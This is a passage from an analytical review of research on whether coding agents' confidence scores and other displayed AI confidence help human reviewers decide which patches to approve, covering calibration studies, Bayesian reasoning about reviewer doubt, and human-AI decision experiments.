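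The AUROC can also mislead because it depends on the mix of patches. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, projects accepted 88.6% of the documentation changes by OpenAI's Codex agent but only about 65% of its pull requests overall. A score could therefore predict merges fairly well just by being higher for documentation changes. Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor had a similar weakness. Nearly all of its test questions asked for a passage from a given text. On the 164 that tested common misconceptions, its AUROC was only 0.62, and the sample was small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.70. To find out whether a score works on security fixes, a team would need to test it on them.

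### How well coding agents predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues trace this line of research to a 2022 result by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. It is harder to predict whether a patch will succeed, because success depends on a long series of steps.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their chances, except within Anthropic's Claude family, where they were less overconfident and ranked the tasks more accurately.

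The researchers then asked ten models for a new estimate after each step of their work on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The final estimate, made after the patch was finished, ranked tasks significantly better than the estimate after the first step for only four of the ten models. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

Kaddour and colleagues studied a situation closer to that at an approval gate. They had three leading models of the time attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average change covers 107 lines in four files. A second agent, running on the same model that wrote the patch, then read the finished patch and the surrounding code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. In a variant, the researchers told this agent to look for bugs before estimating.

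| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For a reviewer, the low values in the AUROC column are a more serious problem than the overconfidence. A team can correct overconfidence by applying Tool C's repair in reverse, lowering the scores until they match the record. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58, since rescaling does not change the order of the patches. The result is close to a real example of Tool A, because a calibrated score that hardly separates good patches from bad ones has to stay near 35% for almost every patch.

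Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell equally for good and bad patches, so rescaling the scores could have done the same. For the other two, they fell further for bad patches, which, if the result holds up, means the instruction helped separate bad patches from good ones. In one task, the patch was meant to make a library catalog return a new identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and an agent with the ordinary instructions gave it 85%. The agent told to look for bugs found that a later function dropped the field before returning the result. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed.

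These figures are rough because they come from 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, and none of the differences between the two sets of instructions is statistically significant. The judging agents could read the code but not run it, whereas a commercial tool can usually run the project's tests before it gives a score. Newer versions of all three models have since come out.

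Zhang and colleagues report better discrimination on SWE-bench Verified. Across their four models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 and an ECE of 0.11 to 0.50. Their track-record method raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.85. A verifier trained on the same outcomes had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81, so training a predictor does not guarantee better discrimination than asking the model. The two studies do not show whether the difference from Kaddour's results comes from the tasks, the models or the way of asking. SWE-bench Verified probably has a wider spread of task difficulty, which would make ranking easier.

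An AUROC of 0.8 is useful, but in one of five random pairs of a good and a bad patch, the bad patch has the higher score. Both studies also counted a patch as good if it passed the benchmark's tests. Stronger tests reject nearly a fifth of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the "good" patches in these figures were bad. Scores may be worse at separating correct patches from incorrect ones than these figures suggest, because incorrect patches that pass the tests are likely to look right to an AI reader too.

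A model that is well calibrated on one kind of task may be poorly calibrated on another. In *LADDER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of only 0.022 on a large set of exam questions, but its average confidence was 10, 34 and 9 points below its actual score on three other tasks. GPT-5.4's average confidence was almost exactly right on one of these three tasks, 36 points too low on another and 25 points too high on the third. So recent models are not always overconfident, and a correction fitted to one kind of work can make the scores worse on another. Zhang and colleagues found that a track record borrowed from another model or another set of tasks usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, but failed where the two models made different mistakes. A team that switches to a new model should therefore check that the old corrections still hold.

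This evidence gives at best partial support to the premise that the score separates good patches from bad ones. The separation ranges from almost none to fairly good, depending on the model, the tasks and the method, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score which case applies. The scores studied are also researchers' own, and those in commercial review tools could be better or worse. A customer can find out only by comparing a tool's scores with what later happened to the patches.

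### The "Confidence Trap" study

One study, *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), appears to test confidence scores on real pull requests. The researchers looked for breaking changes in AI-written contributions to Python projects. A breaking change alters a part of the program that other code relies on, for example by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. They wrote software that compares each file before and after the change and looks for 17 kinds of breaking change. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 94 detections by hand, and one confirmed 90 and the other 88.

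The file changes were grouped by a confidence score from the dataset. The score was 8, 9 or 10 for 99.9% of the pull requests.

| Confidence score | File changes | With a breaking change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 837 | 33 | 3.94% |
| 9 | 7,854 | 311 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 14,509 | 458 | 3.16% |

Ferdous and colleagues use the term "Confidence Trap" for their finding that agents reporting high confidence still introduce breaking changes. They conclude that confidence alone is not enough to decide which changes need review. The rate of breaking changes is about a fifth lower at a score of 10 than at 9, so the score carries some information, but the counts in the table imply an AUROC of only about 0.53.

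The conclusion depends on what the confidence score is meant to predict. A breaking change is not always a mistake. If the task is to remove an outdated function, a correct patch will remove it, so a high confidence score can be justified even when the patch breaks other code. Even a score that perfectly predicted correctness might therefore predict breaking changes poorly.

A more basic doubt is whether the number is the agent's confidence at all. The data come from AIDev, a public collection that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, with fuller records for 33,596 of them from the more popular projects. The paper's overview lists titles, comments, reviews, code changes, linked issues and event histories, but no measure of confidence in a patch. It also lists one automated annotation, a label generated by a GPT model for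 the purpose of each pull request, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

For the first version of the collection, the same researchers had GPT-4.1-mini choose that label from eleven categories, using the title and description of each pull request. The label is not based on the code. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the procedure in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* and describe two stages. If the title begins with a standard prefix, such as "perf" for performance, the prefix decides the label. Otherwise, a language model does. On 28 pull requests that one of Peng's team had also classified by hand, AIDev's labels identified only 53% of the ones about performance.

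The scores may be a model's confidence in its label for each pull request's purpose, rather than an agent's confidence in its patch. A model asked for such a label could easily add a confidence out of ten, and Ferdous and colleagues would have had that number because they used the purpose labels to select their pull requests. This would also explain why almost every score is 8 or higher, since a title like "Fix crash on empty input" clearly describes a bug fix. And five agents from different vendors seem unlikely to all report confidence in their patches on the same scale.

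This evidence is circumstantial, and the source of the score remains unclear. Ferdous and colleagues call it the agent's confidence without naming the field it comes from, and the overview in the dataset paper does not list every field. High scores from the agents themselves would also be unsurprising, given how overconfident agents were in Kaddour's experiment.

If the number measures confidence in the label, we should expect nearly equal rates, because confidence that a change is a bug fix has little to do with whether the change breaks other code. The table would then provide no evidence about how well agents judge their own patches.

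## Why an accurate score can still fail to help a careful reviewer

Even when a tool's scores are well calibrated, a careful reviewer has to combine the score with their own reading of the patch. An ideal reviewer would do this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

### What a doubt is worth

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the patch is good. If the reviewer then raises a doubt,

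new odds = odds from the score × P(doubt | good patch) / P(doubt | bad patch)

where P(doubt | good patch) is the chance that this reviewer raises a doubt about a good patch, and P(doubt | bad patch) is the chance that they raise one about a bad patch. Suppose they raise a doubt about 60% of bad patches and 10% of good ones. A doubt then cuts the odds by a factor of six, from 9 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

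Counting patches gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patches that score 90%, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The reviewer doubts 90 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones, so 90 of the 150 doubted patches are good.

Suppose approving a bad patch does 9 units of harm and rejecting a good one does 1. The reviewer should then approve a patch only if it is at least 90% likely to be good, and should reject all 150 doubtful patches unless a closer look settles the doubt. Rejecting them does 90 units of harm, because 90 of them are good. A reviewer who drops the doubts because the score is high approves the 60 bad patches, which does 540 units of harm. Deferring to the score is therefore an error that adds 450 units of harm per 1,000 patches.

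At a score of 98%, a doubt lowers the probability that the patch is correct to about 89%, just below the threshold for approval. Approving despite the doubt is still an error, but a small one. Among 1,000 such patches, rejecting the doubted ones produces a loss of 98, and approving them produces a loss of 108. Above a break-even score of about 98.2%, the reviewer should approve even with a doubt. At 99%, for example, the probability after a doubt is 94%. When the reviewer has read the patch and has no doubt, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 2.25, and any score above 80% is enough for approval.

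How much a reviewer's doubt should lower confidence in a patch depends on the kind of doubt. Many good patches will look slightly odd to a reviewer, but few will prompt an objection as specific as "`urlize()` has to undo this formatting, and the patch doesn't touch it". If a reviewer raises such objections to about 30% of bad patches and only 1% of good ones, an objection cuts the odds that a patch is good by a factor of 30. For a patch with an accurate score of 98%, the probability that it is good falls to 62%.

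Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence moves a middling probability a lot and a probability near 0% or 100% only a little. People do not seem to update this way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and judged again. Across 60,252 pairs of judgments, people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a strong opinion, and less when they had been unsure. A reviewer who behaved like this would revise their judgment most when a high score contradicted a strong doubt. The AI in the study gave only a verdict, with no confidence score, and some participants knew nothing about its accuracy, so there is no single correct update to compare theirs with. But the pattern also appeared among participants who knew how accurate it was.

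### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if, among good patches and separately among bad ones, the score does not help predict whether the reviewer will raise a doubt. This condition often fails because the tool and the reviewer use the same diff and test results.

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are good. All the good patches pass the project's tests, and so do 100 of the 400 bad ones. The tool bases its score entirely on the tests and correctly gives each of the 700 passing patches an 86% chance of being good. A reviewer sees the score, then sees that the tests passed and counts that as further evidence. Good patches are four times as likely to pass as bad ones, so the reviewer raises the odds from 6 to 1 to 24 to 1, or 96%. The true figure is still 86%, because the score already included the tests. If the reviewer approves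 patches only above 90%, they will now approve all 700 when they should have looked for other evidence first.

A reviewer can make this mistake without calculating anything, just by feeling reassured once by the score and again by the passing tests.

A reviewer's doubt can also be less informative than the first calculation suggests if the reviewer shares the AI's weaknesses. The bad patches that get high scores are probably the ones that look right, and they may fool the reviewer too. Suppose that, among patches scoring 98%, the reviewer still doubts 10% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones. A doubt then halves the odds that the patch is good, leaving a probability of 96%, and the reviewer should approve. The absence of a doubt is even less informative, raising the odds by only an eighth. A team that wants to know how informative its reviewers' doubts are therefore has to measure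 them separately at high and low scores.

The score may also influence how a reviewer reads the patch. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) cites studies of human groups in which members' confidence in their own judgments converged and stayed that way after the group finished working. If a displayed score has a similar effect, reviewers who see it before reading the code will raise fewer doubts about high-scoring patches, whether those patches are good or bad.

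In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how professionals handle overlapping evidence. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-ray, so its evidence overlapped with the radiologists' own. The researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the right answer.

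The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate still. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's probabilities, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI's help made them more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident that a disease was absent or when the AI itself was unsure.

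To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the disease is present, divided by the probability of that prediction if the disease is absent. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and this ratio includes only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion and treated its evidence as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone cannot make the AI's help harmful, but that ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the reader's can. So people can give a machine too little weight in general and still make mistakes by following it.

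Even when a reviewer and an AI are both perfectly calibrated, combining their judgments can produce less accurate decisions than either would make alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the two parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that a rule is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate party only if it in effect always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities offers no such guarantee, and neither does following whoever is more confident. The one exception is that the rule may follow the other party when that party is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when certain.

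The theorem holds because a probability of 95% is an average over all the cases that receive it, and it may be far too high for the cases in which the other party disagrees. The theorem describes the worst case, so a simple rule may still work well for a particular team. But the team needs some reason to expect that, such as grounds for thinking that the errors are independent, or a record of how patches turned out for each combination of score and reviewer's opinion.

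### Scores that fit the reviewer's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated score can keep even a rational person from making the best decisions. By "rational" they mean never less willing to say yes when the score or one's own confidence goes up. The table applies the pattern from their proof to six groups of 100 patches, using made-up numbers. Each entry is the number of good patches in the group.

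| Reviewer's own confidence | Score 76% | Score 81% | Score 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66 | no patches | no patches |
| Medium | 66 | 96 | no patches |
| High | 96 | 66 | 96 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. For example, 162 of the 200 patches that score 81% are good. The reviewer's confidence is informative too, since the share of good patches rises from 66% to 81% to 86% as confidence increases. With a threshold of 90%, the best policy is to approve the three groups with 96 good patches each and reject the other three. But that means approving a patch that scores 81% when the reviewer is moderately confident and rejecting one with the same score when the reviewer is highly confident. A reviewer who is rational in this sense cannot do that, so their best option is to approve only the group in the bottom right corner. If approving a bad patch costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs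 1, their mistakes cost 426, compared with 306 under the best policy.

A score of 81% is right only on average. It is 15 points too low for the patches the reviewer is moderately confident about, and 15 points too high for the ones they are highly confident about.

Reviewers don't have such a table, and few would guess that they should trust a patch less because they liked it more. A truly rational reviewer who had the table might follow it, however odd the policy seemed. The pattern is contrived, but one such reversal is enough for the proof.

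Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition, which they call human-alignment. Whenever the tool and the reviewer are both at least as confident about one group of patches as about another, the first group must contain at least as large a share of good patches. If this condition holds, some rational policy is also the best policy, and if it nearly holds, some rational policy comes close to the best.

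One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the table, the tool would replace every score with 66% or 96%, depending on the group, and the problem would disappear. The tool would need to know how confident the reviewer is, so reviewers would have to record an opinion before seeing the score. The team would also need the outcomes of enough patches at each level of confidence.

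The 2023 paper tested the idea only on existing data from four tasks, such as recognizing a city in a photograph. People with AI help beat the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment, but the tasks also differed in other ways. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment with 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for recalibrating the AI. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

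Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, they chose cards so that a pile with more red cards than the AI's number implied tended to look as if it had fewer. When people's first guess was the less likely color, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

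That gap may not be due to alignment alone, because the groups saw different cards. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison, because its cards were rigged in the same way as the worst-aligned group's but its AI probabilities were multicalibrated. The largest violation of alignment fell from 20 percentage points to 12, and final guesses improved by about two points. Better recalibration might achieve more, but two points is the best available estimate of the gain from changing only the score.

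Alignment could also make a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment, the best policy uses one score cutoff for each level of the person's own confidence. The doubt example has this form, with a cutoff of 98.2% for patches that raise a doubt and 80% for the rest. With four levels of confidence and ten possible scores, a reviewer would learn four cutoffs instead of 40 separate decisions. In simulations on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that looked for cutoffs learned faster than one that treated every combination of confidence and score separately, except on one task where alignment was poor.

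The proof assumes that the learner finds out the right answer whatever they decide, but a code reviewer who rejects a patch usually never learns whether it would have worked.

### When a less accurate AI helps more

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) show that a team choosing between two tools can make a mistake by taking the one that is right more often. They study the discrimination of an AI's confidence, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, and they too measure it with the AUROC.

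Suppose a person who answers 55% of questions correctly can use one of two AIs. The first is right 66% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The person's best option is to accept all its answers and be right 66% of the time. The second is right only 55% of the time, but is confident exactly when it is right. The person can accept its confident answers and answer the other 45% of the questions alone. If they get 55% of those right, their total is about 80%.

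Real confidence scores overlap more than this. For that case, Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy of a person who always goes with whichever answer is more likely to be right:

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + s)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit a) / s − s/2

Here h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The gap s is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Logit x is the logarithm of x / (1 − x), and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. The person overrules a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + s) of its wrong ones. The larger s is, the more these two shares differ.

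Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of colored dots and judged which of four colors was the most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 rounds. We calculated the predictions in the table by applying the formula to a person whose unaided accuracy is 55%, the average for the participants.

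| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People who worked with the least accurate AI did better than those who worked with any of the first three, whose confidence was less informative. However, the participants learned the correct answer after every round, which would have helped them work out how much to trust the AI's confidence. Code reviewers rarely get such feedback. The formula also relies on the independence assumption, that the person does just as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. If a reviewer and a tool tend to make mistakes on the same patches, the gain will be smaller.

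Li and Steyvers note that the sensitivity of an AI's confidence scores, meaning how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, does not matter when the person knows nothing about the task, because that person should always accept the AI's answer. This does not apply to approving code fixes, because a reviewer who could not write a better patch can still reject one with a low score.

An AUROC of 0.99 is also far above the 0.51 to 0.85 that Kaddour's and Zhang's teams measured for coding agents. In the dot experiment, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 improved joint accuracy by only two points.

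## Experiments on displayed confidence outside software

The second premise of the argument for the approval gate is that reviewers check fixes with low scores more closely but still check those with high scores. Most of the evidence comes from outside software, and the most encouraging result comes from a flight simulator.

### Pilots and an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The pilots had a computer aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help them handle it. Ice can cause a stall, in which the aircraft loses lift. The aid was sometimes wrong. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable it was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

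The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation on confidence displays, reports that the aid was 70% reliable overall and that the display covered the current approach and the four before it. It also reports that pilots without the display made about twice as many errors on the main task and wrongly followed the aid more often, especially when they were busy.

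The display did not help the pilots notice a problem that the aid didn't cover. They also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and according to Price they missed every one, with or without the display. McGuirl and Sarter inferred from this that the display had not taken extra attention. Price objects that a task everyone fails cannot show whether the display made a difference. Similarly, a confidence score for the lines in a diff does not help a code reviewer notice a mistake elsewhere, such as the missing change to `urlize()`.

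Price's own experiment found no benefit from displaying confidence. Participants chose a prescription drug plan with help from an aid that showed its confidence in one of several forms, including drawn faces, or not at all. Trust and performance did not differ between participants who saw the aid's confidence and those who did not. Price concludes that the value of displaying confidence may depend on the type of task. McGuirl and Sarter present their findings as applying to fast-moving, event-driven work, a description that fits flying an approach in icy conditions better than reviewing a patch.

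### Following the score without becoming more accurate

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction first. Some code review screens could also require this order. Half of the participants then saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the AI's, and learned the right answer. The confidence scores were well calibrated, and the 40 cases were spread evenly over five confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

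People who saw the scores switched to the AI's prediction significantly more often than people who didn't, and the increase came at scores above 80%. People who saw no score switched about equally often at every confidence level. Below 60%, those who saw the scores seemed to trust the AI slightly less than those who didn't. This pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's prediction. People responded to the score in the right direction, but their final predictions were not significantly more accurate.

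Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the lack of a significant gain in accuracy. The AI was right in 75% of cases and people on their own in 65%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When the AI's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so the extra switching affected few cases. When it was low, the case was usually hard for people too, and keeping their own prediction did not help. Some participants knew that they could see an important fact, marital status, that their version of the AI lacked. This made no significant difference either, but the AI was nearly as accurate without that fact. The experiment could also have missed a small gain because it had only 36 people on each side of the comparison.

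In another experiment, people had little information besides the score. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second and asked whether it contained an enemy target. Before answering, the students saw an aid's confidence that a target was present, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate. With clear images, the students reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of trials at the three levels. False alarms, or reports of a target in an empty image, also rose, from 26% to 40% to 63%.

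Spain and Bliss's figures for clear images don't support their view that the false alarms resemble a form of automation bias. The averages imply that the students found about 59% of the targets at a score of 25% and 81% at a score of 75%. They were readier to report a target at the higher score, as anyone should be when a target is more likely. At 75%, they were right in about 70% of trials, but they would have been right in 75% if they had reported a target every time. If misses and false alarms matter equally, they gave the score too little weight. Similarly, a rise in approvals of bad patches at high scores would not by itself prove automation bias.

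Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw its probability for each possible answer. There were 20 people in each group, and the AI was right on six of every ten problems. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the two groups did about equally well:

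| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities seem to have made people warier of both right and wrong answers. The written explanation helped far more, perhaps because people can check a written argument step by step. On a set of visual puzzles, the explanation had no such advantage.

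On those puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than other groups with AI help. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same responses, accepting the AI's answer if its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one and otherwise keeping the person's answer. The rule was right 69.5% of the time. It may have had some advantage because it was worked out after the experiment, but the gap suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not use.

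Other ways of showing uncertainty can also fail to improve how people rely on AI. According to the literature review in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made people accept fewer of an AI's answers but did not make people more accurate. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested several ways of presenting a model's uncertainty and found that they did not reduce over-reliance.

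### Scores set too high or too low

In these experiments the scores were mostly accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately showed some people scores that were too low or too high. Their 252 participants had to tell whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People get this right about 65% of the time unaided. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and score, and could then change their own answer. They practiced on ten photographs before the 30 that counted.

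In the first experiment, 126 people worked without any feedback.

| Average confidence of the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |

The switching rates look low because they appear to include photographs on which the person already agreed with the AI. When the average score was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. They over-relied on it more when scores were too high and under-relied on it more when scores were too low.

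The inflated scores produced more wrong switches but no more right ones, which is odd because a general push toward the AI should have increased both. Li and colleagues fixed the average score and let individual scores vary by up to 15 points around it, so the three sets of scores may also have differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Poorer separation might then account for some of the damage.

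Most participants with an underconfident or overconfident AI thought its scores were accurate. After the practice round, participants rated the AI as underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, which is no better than guessing.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy, and gave them feedback during the practice round. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly. With the overconfident AI, people switched to wrong answers less often than in the first experiment (32% instead of 41%), but they also switched to right answers less often (20% instead of 27%), and their gain in accuracy changed little, from 7.2 to 8.0 points. People who knew that the AI was underconfident had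 good reason to follow it more, yet their gain was still only 7.0 points. Both groups trusted the AI's answers less than people did in the first experiment, although the answers were just as accurate.

A vendor whose scores are too high should therefore correct them before showing them. Warning reviewers that the tool is overconfident could lead them to reject good patches as well as bad ones. Coding tools' scores can also be off by much more than ten points, as they were in Kaddour's tests.

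*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. This could happen where people would otherwise reject too much good advice, as they did in the data that Berger and colleagues combined. Overstating confidence would be dangerous at an approval gate, however, because it would also push reviewers toward approving bad patches.

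### Scores unrelated to whether the AI is right

Two recent experiments show how people react to confidence that carries no information about correctness. In the first, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that right and wrong verdicts came with high certainty (above 50%) and low certainty equally often.

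Participants used the verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. This 16-point difference could not improve their decisions. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts but only 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they had a much better guide than the certainty score. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. At both levels of certainty, participants most often said they had based their decision on the documents.

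This is the best evidence in these experiments that people may still check a verdict when its score is high. But checking was unusually easy here, and people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. A written explanation also seems to have replaced some of the checking. Of the people who got one, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw only the verdict and its certainty.

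In the second experiment, people appeared to resist an AI's confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people short accounts of events such as car accidents, half of which were deceptive, in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. A made-up AI rated each account from −50 (confident that it was a lie) to 50 (confident that it was true), and participants then rated it on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the others. The researchers assigned its confidence at random, so an extreme rating was no more likely to be right than a cautious one.

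People's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it rated an account as a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it rated an account as true. The gap widened as the AI became more confident. People's changes made the accurate AI's judgments worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people did no better than the AI alone, which was close to chance.

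Part of this result is arithmetic. A person who always halves the AI's rating will move 5 points away from a rating of −10 and 20 points away from a rating of −40, even if they distrust confident ratings no more than others. Arithmetic cannot explain the whole result, because people moved further from more confident ratings only when the AI rated an account as a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

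The reluctance to accuse someone may not carry over to code review, because rejecting a machine-written patch accuses nobody. But if reviewers presume that a patch is fine unless something looks wrong, they might resist a confident warning more than a confident recommendation to merge. The opposite would be safer when merging a bad patch does more harm than rejecting a good one.

### Help where the AI is unsure

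Telling reviewers to look harder at low-scoring patches makes sense only if the extra scrutiny improves their decisions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on subjects including general knowledge, long documents and deception. They selected 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. Unaided people answered 28.4% correctly. People who first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, answered 38.3% correctly, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

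The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong. People were adopting good answers more than they were catching the bad ones that an approval gate is meant to stop.

Xu and colleagues report that the model's confidence scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Its lowest scores did pick out hard questions, since it got 37.7% of these right, compared with 68.9% overall. But the questions were also hard for people, who got at least 43.5% right overall without help. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions. Zhang and colleagues found the same overlap between human and AI errors with the census data.

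### Why the results differ

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. According to MIT Sloan, it covered 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A follow-up, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), adds that the combination tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Displaying the AI's confidence did not explain why some combinations did better than others.

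That finding counts against any general claim that confidence scores help. But it comes from comparing different experiments on different tasks, so it could miss a benefit that appears only in some circumstances. The standard is also strict, because a person who improves greatly with an AI's help still doesn't meet it if the AI alone would have done better.

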